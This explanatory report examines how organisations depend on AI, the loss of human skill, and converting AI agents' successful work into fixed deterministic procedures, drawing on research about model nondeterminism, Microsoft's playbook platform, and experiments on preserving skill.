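# Reliance on AI, the loss of human skill, and whether organisations can move to codified deterministic processes

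## What it means to depend on AI and to codify a process

Since the early 2020s, companies, hospitals and public offices have handed a growing share of routine work to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models draft replies to customers, read invoices and sort incident reports. A process is AI-dependent when an organisation cannot complete it to the usual standard unless a model is available during the work. This dependence exposes the organisation to the model's errors, price and outages. It may also leave staff unable to do the work themselves, or cause them to miss the model's mistakes.

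One proposed remedy is to codify the process, which means writing the procedure as explicit rules or program code that other people can read, test and run. Businesses have done this with payroll for as long as they have had computers. The newer idea is to use AI to discover the procedure. A model works through real cases, engineers or software extract the steps that succeeded, and an ordinary program then runs those steps with little or no AI. People who study the problem disagree about whether this makes an organisation less dependent and whether it benefits the skills of its staff.

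### One refund, handled three ways

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave inconsistently, uses a customer who disputes a refund as its running example. A trained clerk could settle the dispute. An agent, which is a language model that chooses its own next steps and carries them out with software tools, could also settle it, using tools to look up orders, issue credits and pass the matter to a human. A short program could do it too, by comparing the purchase date with the refund window and then paying or declining.

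| | Skilled clerk | Model consulted on every case | Fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The clerk, who can make an exception the policy did not foresee | The model, within its instructions and the tools it may use | Whoever wrote and approved the rules, before the case arrived |
| What varies between runs | Judgement, from clerk to clerk and from a good day to a bad one | Wording, the order of steps, sometimes the outcome | Nothing, if the inputs are the same |
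| What a repairer must know | The policy, and how to explain it | The policy, and how the model responds to changed instructions | The policy, and how to read the code |

The bottom row matters once something goes wrong. Suppose the shop has been turning down valid claims on gifts. If a clerk made the decisions, a manager can talk to the clerk. With fixed code, a programmer finds the condition that rejects gifts and changes it. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, count this as a major advantage in regulated work such as medical billing, because every decision traces to a particular line of the program. An agent has no such line to change, so someone has to edit its instructions, rerun a batch of old cases and see whether the error has become rarer.

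Code also has a drawback for the clerk. *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici) cites Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 observation that a computer system embodies assumptions about how people should do the work, so formal rules replace the worker's discretion. The clerk who would have made an exception for the gift may no longer have the authority to make one, or the chance to learn when one is warranted.

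### Why a model answers the same request differently

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and it is also the unit in which suppliers measure and bill the model's use. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature setting. Low values concentrate the probability on the top-scoring token, and high values spread it out. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a refund agent with four possible next moves. At T = 1, the probabilities are 63.7% for looking up the order, 20.2% for escalating, 14.2% for asking a clarifying question and 1.9% for denying the request. The software then draws at random from that distribution. If a thousand customers sent the identical message, the agent's first move would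 be to deny the request for about 19 of them. That number would rise to about 79 at T = 2 and fall to about one at T = 0.5.

In an agent, a small difference like this grows. If one run starts by looking up the order and another starts by escalating, only the first has the purchase date for its next step, so the two may never converge.

In practice, the answers still vary when the temperature is set to zero, even though the software then always takes the top-scoring token. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ gives 0 if the machine works from left to right, and 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. A server groups requests from many customers into batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the customer can't control that. The batch size changes the order of addition, and a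 difference in the last digit can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, measures the effect. The company's researchers asked one model for a short account of the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there. This difference is harmless, but nothing in the mechanism prevents harmful ones. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same dependence on batching in both production systems and offline tests.

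The researchers fixed this by substituting routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts then came out identical. The fix made the model slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. So an organisation that runs its own model can have repeatable output if it accepts slower processing. It still would not have a codified process, because a repeatable model contains no rules that a colleague could read and correct.

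A process is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output, even if that output is wrong. A refund program with the wrong cut-off date, for example, rejects the same valid claims every day. Hydari and Iqbal similarly note that a model that always picks the most likely token produces repeatable text, which can also be repetitive. The input includes any data the program reads, so if someone edits a record in a live order database, a program that reads it receives a new input and may well give a different answer.

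One practical merit of consistent error is that testers can find it. If fixed code mishandles a certain kind of claim, a single test of that claim exposes the fault. The toy agent has a 1.9% chance of an opening denial, and there is a more than one in three chance that no such denial appears in fifty test runs.

### Dependence at build time and at run time

Build time is when people or machines design a procedure and write it down. Run time is when the procedure handles actual cases. Trooskens and colleagues base their whole argument on this distinction, observing that many business workflows "require intelligence to *design* but not to *execute* repeatedly". A model that writes a refund program once, and processes no refunds itself, is used only at build time.

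Some steps are hard to codify. A program can route an invoice by fixed rules and still need a model to find the total on a smudged scan from an unfamiliar supplier. Trooskens and colleagues handle such steps with what may be called a bounded model call, in which fixed code requests one narrow output in a preset format and determines everything that follows. The process still depends on the model at run time, but only for that step, so the invoice has to wait if the model is down.

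Codifying a process can reduce or remove an organisation's dependence on AI to run it without reducing its dependence on AI to build it. Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, describes a case from the network operations of Microsoft's cloud business, where a platform converts an agent's repeated successes into fixed procedures. A firmware update changed the format in which a device reported its status, and one fixed procedure could no longer parse the report. The platform moved the procedure back to a form that includes a model, the model processed the new format, and after a series of error-free runs the platform restored the version without AI. Malik presents the episode as a strength, since no human had to decide when to switch. For an organisation worried about dependence, the episode is more ambiguous, because the fixed procedure worked without a model only until the format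 changed, and then immediately needed either a model or a person who understood both the device and the code.

If every AI model became unavailable for a week, a process with run-time dependence would stop on the first morning. A process with only build-time dependence would carry on, perhaps for the whole week, until a supplier changed a form or a new kind of case turned up. The outcome would then depend on who was left on the staff and what they could still do.

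### Lost skill, unformed skill and careless checking

Deskilling, in the sense relevant here, is the loss of a skill that a person or organisation once had. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants who had worked with an automated accounting system for more than a decade. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, when the company took the system away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system was conventional software with no AI, which is evidence that fixed code does not protect skill by itself. Crowston and Bolici use the word differently, to mean that the work left to humans demands less skill than it did before. This change in the job can happen well before the worker loses any ability.

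A learner may never acquire a skill if AI does the practice work. This report calls that unformed skill. Medical writers call it "never-skilling", a term that *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits to Berzin and Topol. In a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learnt. The assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the assisted engineers did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors. One task and one quiz cannot show what happens over a career, but the result shows why output with AI is a poor guide to unaided performance, which is how well people do without AI.

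Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little because it usually works, and it can affect even people whose skills are intact. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, it arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. Crowston and Bolici describe an experiment in which recruiters assessed job applications with AI aids of differing quality. Those with the less accurate aid read the applications more carefully and assessed them more accurately than recruiters who had the better aid and relied on it.

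Automation bias is following a system's output over other evidence, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a clinician shows automation bias by dropping a correct diagnosis after seeing a wrong suggestion from the AI. The boundary between automation bias and complacency is not settled. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to the failure to notice missing advice.

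These problems need different remedies. Practice may restore a skill that has faded, but a trainee who never learned it needs teaching. Practice and teaching both do little for an expert who has the skill but has stopped checking the AI's output.

### Why organisations are asking now

The share of US doctors using generative AI at work at least once a week rose from 38% to 74% in a year, and the share of nurses from 46% to 70%, according to Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). In the survey, 77% of the doctors and 70% of the nurses were concerned about deskilling through over-reliance on AI. Ipsos polled 203 doctors and 152 nurses from online panels for the survey in March 2026. The samples are small enough that the gap between the two professions could easily be chance, but the majority in each is clear. Wolters Kluwer sells an AI product for clinical decisions,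 as the trade news site Healthcare Dive points out, so it has a commercial interest in how clinicians judge whether tools are trustworthy.

Business leaders give a similar account. Goel, Martin and Kaffe (2026), in *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills*, surveyed 70 senior executives for the consultancy BCG. Half said they already saw deskilling in their organisations, and more than 60% expected it to become a material threat within three to five years. Almost 90% identified staff relying on AI output without challenging it as a symptom, and 53% identified slower development of junior employees. Only one company in ten had a strategy or targeted initiatives to address the problem, and a third had not explicitly discussed it.

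Both surveys record opinions, which explain why the subject has reached boardrooms but are weak evidence of how much skill anyone has lost. No one tested the doctors, nurses or executives' staff without AI, and an executive who reports fading judgement among employees may be seeing the effects of haste, turnover or a change in what the firm rewards. Measured evidence exists for a few groups, including Polish endoscopists whose unaided detection rate fell after they began working with an AI tool.

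### The positions and what divides them

The codifying position (Trooskens and colleagues; Malik) is to use AI to work out a procedure and then run it as fixed code wherever rules can do the job. The practice position (Goel and colleagues) is to keep AI in daily work and protect skill deliberately, for instance with AI-free sessions or a rule that juniors attempt a problem before they open the tool. The adaptation position is to keep AI in the work and let the skills change, so that a doctor's core competence becomes checking and overseeing AI output. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes this as one of several paths, along with outright skill loss.

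Malik argues for codifying processes on the grounds of cost, speed and safety. The claim that codifying would also preserve human skill is separate and needs its own evidence.

The choice between these positions depends largely on whether AI use erodes skill, and in whom. If the loss is slight, the drills that the practice position calls for are unnecessary. The adaptation position makes everyone a checker of the AI's work, so it depends on whether people still catch the AI's mistakes. The codifying position depends on how much work people can write down as rules, whether people who maintain fixed code stay more capable than people who consult a model, whether the conversion is worth its cost, and whether the resulting process is safer.

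## The case for converting AI work into fixed procedures

An agent that has settled five hundred refund disputes of the same kind still works out the next one from the beginning, and the company pays for every step again. *TraceCompiler* (2026), which presents a method for turning agents' logs into programs, attributes most of this expense to treating every request as new. Malik makes the same complaint about network repairs, where the platform discards the steps an agent used to fix a fault, so the next identical fault costs as much to fix and may get a worse solution.

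People who favour codifying AI work would reduce this waste by dividing tasks between AI and code. *Offload Deterministic*, a page of advice for programmers, summarises the division as "Use AI to explore. Use code to repeat."

The second argument for fixed procedures is reliability. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that a model should not control loops, branches and the order of steps, however cheap it becomes. They give the example of fetching eight web pages, summarising each one and writing a report. A three-line loop visits all eight pages, whereas a model that chooses its next step each time may fetch one page twice, skip another or start the report early. Mistakes become more likely as tasks get longer. If an agent makes the right choice 99% of the time and a task takes 50 choices, only about 61% of runs are free of mistakes.

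That calculation assumes that the agent never corrects its own mistakes, though agents often do. The argument also weakens as models improve. An agent that makes each choice correctly 99.99% of the time would complete the same task without error 99.5% of the time, which many offices would accept. Qi and colleagues concede that exploratory work with no known structure may suit an agent better. So their argument is strongest for long, repetitive jobs where an occasional mistake has serious consequences.

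*Agents as scaffolding for recurring tasks*, a post on an engineering blog, describes an agent at a software company that was supposed to warn colleagues only about critical security flaws. The author rewrote its instructions repeatedly, with orders in capital letters, but the agent still passed on less serious alerts. Each incoming alert already included its severity, so no model was needed to judge it, and the author had a script read the severity and discard the minor alerts. Agents still work out which team should fix the flaw and write the message. By the author's account, the new version works every time.

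### How Microsoft's platform turns an agent's work into code

Malik's *Progressive Crystallization* describes in detail a platform that applies the proposal in production. The platform handles tens of thousands of incidents a month in Microsoft's cloud network and stores procedures as "playbooks", which Malik sorts into three types.

| | Agent-run (Type 3) | Hybrid (Type 2) | Deterministic (Type 1) |
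|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what chooses the steps | An agent, within set limits | Fixed code | Fixed code |
| What the model does | Investigates and plans | Interprets, classifies or summarises at certain steps | Nothing |
| Tokens per run | 10,000 to 50,000 | 1,000 to 5,000 | None |
| Reproducibility, according to Malik | About 50% | About 90% | 100% |

Suppose a network port starts losing traffic and no playbook covers the fault. An agent investigates. It can read device records freely, but a person must approve any change to the equipment. The agent finds that restarting the port fixes the fault, and the platform confirms the fix.

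Software then extracts the successful path from the trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's steps and their results. It lists the tool calls in order, identifies the conditions the agent acted on, and works out which steps depend on earlier results. It replaces details specific to this incident, such as the device's name and the time, with blanks to fill in for the next one. It also turns each human approval into a compulsory stop. The result is a reusable template that an agent still runs.

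The template becomes a hybrid playbook after at least 10 successful runs, provided that at least 90% of runs followed the same sequence of actions, there were no safety violations, and no human recently overrode the agent. The new playbook must pass tests that the platform writes from the successful traces. It uses a rule wherever the model always gave the same classification, but keeps a narrow request to the model where the reasoning varied and the outcome did not.

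Removing the model altogether requires at least 50 successful hybrid runs and 99% consistency in the model's classifications. The rules must cover every input variation seen so far, and all tests must pass with the model switched off. A person then reviews the logic. Malik presents these thresholds as defaults that an organisation can change.

In 50 runs with one classification each, the 99% requirement allows no disagreements, because a single one lowers consistency to 98% and delays the playbook's promotion. But 50 clean runs are weak evidence about rare events. A procedure that fails on one incident in twenty still has about an 8% chance of handling 50 in a row correctly. The tests offer limited protection because they come from the same traces as the procedure, so a situation missing from the traces will probably be missing from the tests too. Malik acknowledges that the platform can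 promote a playbook too early, after too few examples, and relies on the human review and on demotion to limit the damage.

A playbook automatically goes back to a type that uses more AI if it fails to run, violates a safety rule or fails one of its tests. The firmware update described earlier triggered this demotion because the parser, the part of the program that reads the device's report, stopped working. The problem would have been harder to catch if the new format had put a different number where the parser expected the old one, because the program could have kept running with the wrong value until a test or safety check exposed it.

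Malik says the whole process works "without human rewriting", and engineers don't have to write the playbooks. But the last promotion still requires someone who can read the logic and judge whether it suits the network.

### Eight months in production

When the platform launched, agents handled essentially every incident. After eight months, deterministic playbooks handled about 45% of runs, hybrid playbooks about 30%, and agents the remaining 25%. The agent cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled, which implies that total spending on agents fell by about 40% or more.

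The change in the mix is large enough to explain the saving. At the midpoint of each token range in the table, an average incident would have used 30,000 tokens at launch and about 8,400 after eight months, a fall of 72%. The quarter of incidents that agents still run would account for nearly nine-tenths of the remaining tokens. Further savings would therefore have to come mostly from the least familiar faults, which are the hardest to convert into fixed procedures.

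This is still thin evidence for a general claim. It comes from one author writing about one platform at the author's own employer, and Malik acknowledges that the figures are observations rather than a controlled comparison. Token prices may have changed over the eight months. If the additional incidents were mostly simple faults that already had playbooks, the share handled deterministically would have risen and the average cost fallen without any new conversions. Malik also expects smaller benefits where most incidents are new.

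Malik also reports that the platform resolves over 90% of common kinds of incident without human help, that repairs take minutes instead of hours, and that fewer than 5% of repairs are unnecessary. Malik's earlier paper, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), gives the same results for the agent platform as a whole, without attributing them to conversion. These results suggest that quality held up while the cost fell, but not that replacing agents with code made the repairs better.

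### An insurance decision made by rules

Network faults often recur in nearly the same form. Decisions about people vary more, and Trooskens and colleagues give an example of one in an appendix to *Compiled AI*. American health insurers often require prior authorisation, which means that the insurer must agree to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. The example concerns GLP-1 drugs, which doctors prescribe for type 2 diabetes and for obesity. It is an illustration of the design, with no results from real patients. The program works in four steps:

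1. A bounded model call reads the patient's notes and returns four facts: whether the patient has a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, the current A1C (a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months), the body mass index (BMI), and whether a treatment that the insurer wants patients to try first has already failed.
2. If the A1C is not between 3 and 20, the program sends the case to a person, because the model has probably misread the notes.
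3. Fixed rules approve any patient with type 2 diabetes. They also approve a patient with a BMI of at least 30 for whom the first treatment has failed. They deny everyone else.
4. The program records the decision and the version of the rules that produced it.

A patient might have a BMI of 34, an A1C of 5.6 and no diabetes. Mentions that an earlier drug did not work are scattered across her notes from several visits. Finding them takes some reading skill, and the model does this step. The second rule then approves the request, and the record lists her BMI and the failed treatment as the reasons.

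A cardiologist might request the drug for a man with a BMI of 28 and no diabetes because the man has just had a heart attack. None of the four fields can record a heart attack, so the rules never receive that fact, even if the model processes the sentence that mentions it. His A1C is normal, so the case does not go to a person, and the program denies the request on the grounds that he does not meet the criteria. The record does not show whether the insurer intended this or nobody thought of heart patients when writing the rules.

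The insurer could change the last rule so that the program sends unmatched cases to a person instead of denying them. The code change is easy, but it requires reviewers who can judge unusual cases even though they no longer see ordinary ones. The insurer could also add a field for other medically relevant information and have a model weigh it, but that would bring back the variable judgement the design was meant to remove.

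The example's written specification also calls for a check that the BMI lies between 10 and 100, but the code mistakenly checks only the A1C. Neither approval rule uses the A1C, while the BMI can decide the case. If the model lost a decimal point and returned a BMI of 240 instead of 24.0, the program would approve a patient whose first treatment had failed. Finding the omission takes only a minute or two, but it requires someone to compare the specification with the code.

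### Where the procedure comes from

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the idea, a system at the Chinese technology company Alibaba in which human experts write the procedure as a program called a blueprint. The program uses a model for limited jobs such as interpreting an error log, but the model never decides what happens next.

One of their blueprints diagnoses servers that have run out of memory. Engineers find the cause by copying the server's memory, which briefly freezes the server, so they are supposed to stop sending customers to it first. About six times a quarter, a copy went ahead on a server that was still handling customers. The blueprint includes a check that prevents copying until the server is out of service, and after its introduction the count fell to zero. The time from alert to reviewed draft report also fell,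 from about 30 minutes to about five. These are the company's own operational figures, with no controlled comparison, but it is easy to see how the check would produce the first result.

Putting a rule into code can be more reliable than giving it to a model as an instruction. Qiu and colleagues tested this on TravelPlanner, a set of trip-planning exercises with constraints such as never visiting the same restaurant twice. Their coded system met all the constraints on 36% of 1,000 trips, against 18% for the best rival agent using the same model. When they gave the rival agents the full list of rules as written instructions and ran 100 trips, the coded system still scored 37.2 on their measure of satisfied constraints, against 24.5 for the best rival. A model can fail to follow an instruction about restaurants, but the program prevents repeat visits by removing each restaurant from the list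 once the traveller has used it.

The paper's numbers need some caution because they are not all consistent. It counts 11 breaches of common-sense rules across the 1,000 trips but also reports that about 46% of the plans failed at least one common-sense test. The coded system also broke more of the travellers' explicit requirements, such as budgets, than the best rival did, with 336 breaches against 265. The code enforced only the rules written into it, and Qiu and colleagues explain that their blueprint concentrated on the unstated ones. They say more checks would close the gap.

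Experts no longer have to write every line. Qiu and colleagues report that people produced 53 blueprints in conversation with an agent, and over 90% passed a basic trial and gained a reviewer's approval within five rounds. The difficult cases that remained included contradictory business rules, which better programming could not fix because the owner of the rules had to decide what the business wanted.

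In a test at the chipmaker NVIDIA, a model did poorly at writing procedures from instructions alone, before anyone had done the task. *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the test, which covered 87 tasks that came with written guidance. On the 84 tasks that finished in time, writing a program and running it once typically took 24% more tokens than letting the agent do the job directly. The programs failed visibly on 32 tasks, often because the model had wrongly guessed details such as a file's location. On ten others, the program gave a wrong answer with no error message.

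Ni and colleagues then let an agent complete each task once and built the program from the record of its steps. Repeating the same request used 81% fewer tokens with one Claude model and 74% fewer with another, at similar scores. Three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, also scored 12 to 25 percentage points higher with procedures derived from another model's work, and used far fewer tokens. These results are the best experimental support for the claim that a task can take more intelligence to design than to repeat. Repeating an identical request is the easiest case, but the procedures also stayed effective when the researchers varied the requests in controlled ways.

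A single trace records only the branch that the agent took on that run. Ni and colleagues hand any failed step back to the model while the rest of the procedure continues as code. Malik's platform instead waits for dozens of runs before it removes the model, which is slower but exposes more of the variation. Even so, a compiled procedure may still fail at some tasks the agent could do. In *Workflow-Localized Mechanism Learning* (2026), the compiled version completed 40 of the 46 tasks on which the agent had succeeded and used 85% fewer tokens.

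Work that nobody yet understands well is harder still. *Building internal agents* (lethain, 2026) draws on experience at Imprint, a co-branded credit card company. Imprint's code-driven workflows "have always worked well" because the problem is narrow and familiar by the time anyone builds one. The company has not found a way to handle less familiar workflows without an engineer studying each one, so designing each new process still depends partly on human intelligence.

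### The missing evidence on human skill

This research measures tokens, minutes, errors and completed tasks, but rarely what staff can do. Malik, Qiu and colleagues, and Trooskens and colleagues all report how their systems perform. None tested employees with the system switched off, before and after a conversion.

Where the literature mentions skill, it is usually as a hope or a recommendation. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) encourages organisations, in its ethics statement, to support "workforce transition and skill development". Malik's earlier paper says playbooks have the benefit of preserving knowledge that only senior engineers used to have. That protects the company when a senior engineer resigns, but it doesn't ensure that the engineer's successor could diagnose a fault the playbook doesn't cover.

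Some writers expect the opposite effect. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software engineering with agents, warns that automation can leave operators with the rare and difficult cases but without the routine practice that would prepare them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the same concern about junior staff, who build expertise through the narrow, repetitive tasks that organisations are likely to hand over first. It proposes software that deliberately assigns such tasks to juniors and withdraws its help as they improve. Both papers argue from how people learn and offer no measurements of their own on this point. Their reasoning applies to fixed code as much as to agents, since both take away routine cases.

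Anyone who claims that codifying work cures skill loss therefore has to show what people do with the code afterwards. Engineers who regularly read the procedures, question them and work some cases by hand might stay capable. But Alibaba's memory blueprint suggests that the job may require little contact with the procedures. Engineers used to take about half an hour to diagnose one of these faults. In Qiu and colleagues' example, the engineer on call approved the finished draft after 75 seconds.

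## Two cases for keeping AI in the work

The practice position and the adaptation position both keep the model in routine cases, whereas converting a process to code removes it. A shop that followed the practice position would let its refund clerks consult a model but have them settle some disputes on their own to keep up the skill. Under the adaptation position, the shop would let the clerks' knowledge of the refund rules fade and train them to check the model's decisions.

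### Attempt first, consult later

Advocates of practice believe the harm depends on how much thinking people hand over to AI, and that merely having it available does little damage. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people used AI more when requests were cheaper, and those who asked for help did worse once the AI was gone. How much reasoning people did themselves predicted their later skill better than how many requests they made. People chose how much help to request, so weaker solvers may simply have asked for more.

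The paper suggests software that asks the user for a first attempt, delays its help, gives partial hints or prompts the user to reflect. *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026) proposes a similar "think-first" routine, in which students write down their own interpretation or strategy and then ask the AI to challenge it. A refund clerk might type "outside the window, but it was a gift, so probably pay" before seeing the model's answer. The clerk then has to remember and apply the rule, and has an answer to compare with the model's.

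*The Effortless Trap* (2026) sets out a longer sequence for teaching. Students make the first hard attempt without AI, then use it for feedback and drill, and finally show what they can do without it. AI may take over work that is not part of the skill being taught, such as formatting or looking things up. A school therefore needs a separate rule for each skill rather than a general policy for or against AI.

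Shiri Melumad, a marketing professor at Wharton, would bring the same friction into companies. Firms could require employees to explain their reasoning before they accept an AI recommendation, or build in-house tools that ask follow-up questions, according to Wharton Human-AI Research's *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?* (2026). In one of Melumad's studies, people learned about a subject from either ChatGPT or a Google search and then wrote advice on it. Independent evaluators found the ChatGPT group's advice less persuasive, even when the facts were identical.

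These measures mostly concern people who are still learning. For doctors who once had a skill and are losing it, *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, recommends bringing back the practice that AI displaced. It describes this kind of loss as the easiest to detect, because assessments that used to show competence now show decline. Doctors have to take those assessments without AI for the decline to show, so advocates of practice also want periodic unaided tests.

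### An experiment with fractions

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could protect a skill without refusing to give answers. They recruited UK residents online in August 2026 and analysed data from 704 adults aged 18 to 80. Participants read a short review of the rules for fractions and practised on ten problems, seeing the correct solution after each. They then did six new problems without help.

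The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One had no AI, and the other four had a chatbot that explained the method by default and gave the full answer only on request. Two of the chatbot groups also received metacognitive feedback, which is feedback about one's own thinking. After each problem, a short message described how the person had used the chatbot, what that meant for their practice and what to notice about their understanding, but it never told them to ask for less help.

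Two groups earned points according to effort, and one of them also had the feedback. A correct answer was worth ten points if the person worked alone or asked only for guidance, five if they requested an intermediate result, and one if they requested the full answer. The points had no cash value.

| Group | People | Practice problems with a request for the full answer | Correct in practice | Correct on the unaided test |
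|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | Not applicable | 68% | 65% |
| Chatbot only | 137 | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| Chatbot and feedback | 144 | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| Chatbot and points | 138 | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| Chatbot, feedback and points | 139 | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues compared the two groups that received feedback with the two chatbot groups that did not. Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would request a full answer and raised the odds of a correct answer on the unaided test by about half. The improvement looks smaller in average test scores, which were about 65.5% with feedback and about 60% without it, a difference of one-third of a question out of six. The points had no clear effect on either outcome.

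The results for feedback are also statistically fragile. The researchers had committed in advance to one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, and both results passed. Under the more common two-sided test, both would have narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold. Some of the difference in test scores arose because the group that had only points did poorly.

The two groups with feedback did about as well on the unaided test as the group without AI, and the half-point difference in their favour could easily be chance. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that raising unaided performance above that level is a further challenge. A company that copied the design might prevent a loss of skill, but it has no reason from this experiment to expect better unaided work from its staff than from people who practise without AI.

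People with only the chatbot scored three points lower than people without AI, so there was little loss to prevent. The difference could be chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out substantial harm. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found clearer harm with similar problems. Maier and colleagues suspect that their chatbot did less damage because people had to ask for a full answer. Fewer than 40% of those with only the chatbot did so, whereas 61% of Liu and colleagues' participants reported using the AI mainly to get answers.

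If that explanation is right, having the software wait for an explicit request would protect some skill with almost no downside. But the people in the newer experiment also knew that a test without AI was coming, which gave them a reason to practise, whereas Liu and colleagues removed the AI without warning. Most office workers face no such test unless their employer schedules one.

The feedback worked mainly by making people less likely to keep asking for full answers. About 38% of people with feedback alone asked for at least one full answer, almost the same share as with the chatbot alone. But after requesting one, people requested another on the next problem 56% of the time with feedback and 70% of the time without it. Points made people consult the chatbot less often, but when they did consult it, they still asked for the full answer on 63% of problems, compared with 51% with feedback.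 Making people give up points to use AI seems to have discouraged useful questions as well as lazy ones.

The unaided test came immediately after a short practice session, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit lasts. Brushing up on fractions for an afternoon is also not much like an experienced claims handler's gradual loss of skill.

### Pilots who fly by hand

Aviation regulators have worked out how an organisation might keep its staff skilled at work that machines usually do. *Flightpath Management* (2022), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), advises airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand, at least periodically for the entire departure and arrival, and potentially for the entire flight. AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots* reports that a draft of the circular warned that pilots may be less proficient than they need to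 be when they suddenly have to take control.

The circular also recommends practising with different combinations of automation. A pilot can turn off the autopilot but keep the autothrottle, which manages engine power, or turn off both and keep the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. An office could copy this by letting AI collect the records for a refund dispute while the clerk makes the decision unaided.

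A separate FAA safety alert recommends that directors of operations, training managers, check pilots and flight crews work together to put the advice into company policy, ground training, flight training and proficiency checks. The alert accepts quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, only if they are based on scientific evidence. Companies that want to schedule work without AI have the same difficulty justifying a quota, because the puzzle and fraction experiments did not measure how many hours of unaided work maintain a skill. A firm that sets one AI-free day a month is guessing that this is enough.

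Practice on real flights carries some risk. EASA, the European regulator, encourages manual flying in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights, but wants a careful assessment of the conditions first. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, also recommends that operators formally assess the risks. For much of their work, office staff can practise more safely by deciding closed cases again and comparing their decisions with what happened.

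All of this is advice, and EASA concluded that the problem did not warrant a safety directive. But airlines already operate under binding training rules, which the FAA's circular is meant to help them meet. A company that processes invoices has no comparable regulator checking whether its clerks can still process them by hand.

### Who pays for the practice

Suppose a clerk settles 40 disputes a day with AI and 20 without it. Working without AI one day in every ten would reduce the clerk's output over those ten days from 400 disputes to 380, or by 5%. If a better model raised the daily figure with AI to 100, the same practice day would reduce output by 8%. The share of output lost to practice therefore grows as AI improves, although it can never exceed the 10% of working time spent on practice. Airlines have an easier choice, because a plane whose pilot flies the departure by hand still arrives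 at about the same time.

The company bears this cost immediately, while the benefit comes later and may go to a competitor if the clerk changes jobs. Some employers may not want the skill at all. Newport's *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling* revives the political economist Harry Braverman's 1974 argument that companies deskill workers because it makes them easier to control. Newport expects fewer and worse-paid jobs for programmers who manage AI agents, which would cut one of a technology company's largest expenses. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, also warns that wages will fall if people with little training can do the same work with AI.

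Newport argues from incentives and gives no measurements, but the conflict is plausible. Under the practice position, employers should spend money on keeping their staff skilled, and skilled staff can ask for higher pay. Few companies in the BCG survey had any strategy against deskilling.

Firms would probably accept changes to software more readily. Melumad thinks they could easily build friction into their in-house tools. In the fraction experiment, people who had feedback as well as the chatbot got 79% of the practice problems right, compared with 77% for people who had only the chatbot, so the feedback did not make their assisted work less accurate. It may still have slowed them down, which would matter to a business.

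But the best evidence for the cheap measures comes from learners. An experienced accountant who no longer does reconciliations may need to do some again, and a message about AI habits would not replace that practice. Outside safety-critical work, firms will probably adopt the software changes first and put off days without AI until a regulator, insurer or major client demands them.

### The case for letting skills go

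Defenders of the adaptation position object that the practice position often protects skills nobody needs. In his Atlantic essay *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that most deskilling is benign in the long view. Sailors stopped navigating by sextant once they had satellite navigation. Model T owners had to patch tubes and set the ignition by ear, which drivers of modern cars no longer do. Each time, he says, individual mastery declined while overall performance improved.

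Losing a skill can also free people for better work. When spreadsheets began adding up columns, accountants could spend more time on tax strategy and risk. Appiah says machinery in a Boston bakery opened jobs to a wider range of people by removing the burns and heavy lifting, although he notes that their wages were lower. The philosopher Andy Clark, known for arguing that tools can become part of a person's thinking, goes further in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) and calls it "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems".

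Appiah's central point is that we should compare people who use AI with people who don't. He applies this to the Polish endoscopists, whose unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points. Another study pooled data from 24,000 patients and found that AI assistance raised overall detection by about 20%. Appiah concludes that doctors would be irresponsible to refuse the tool out of pride.

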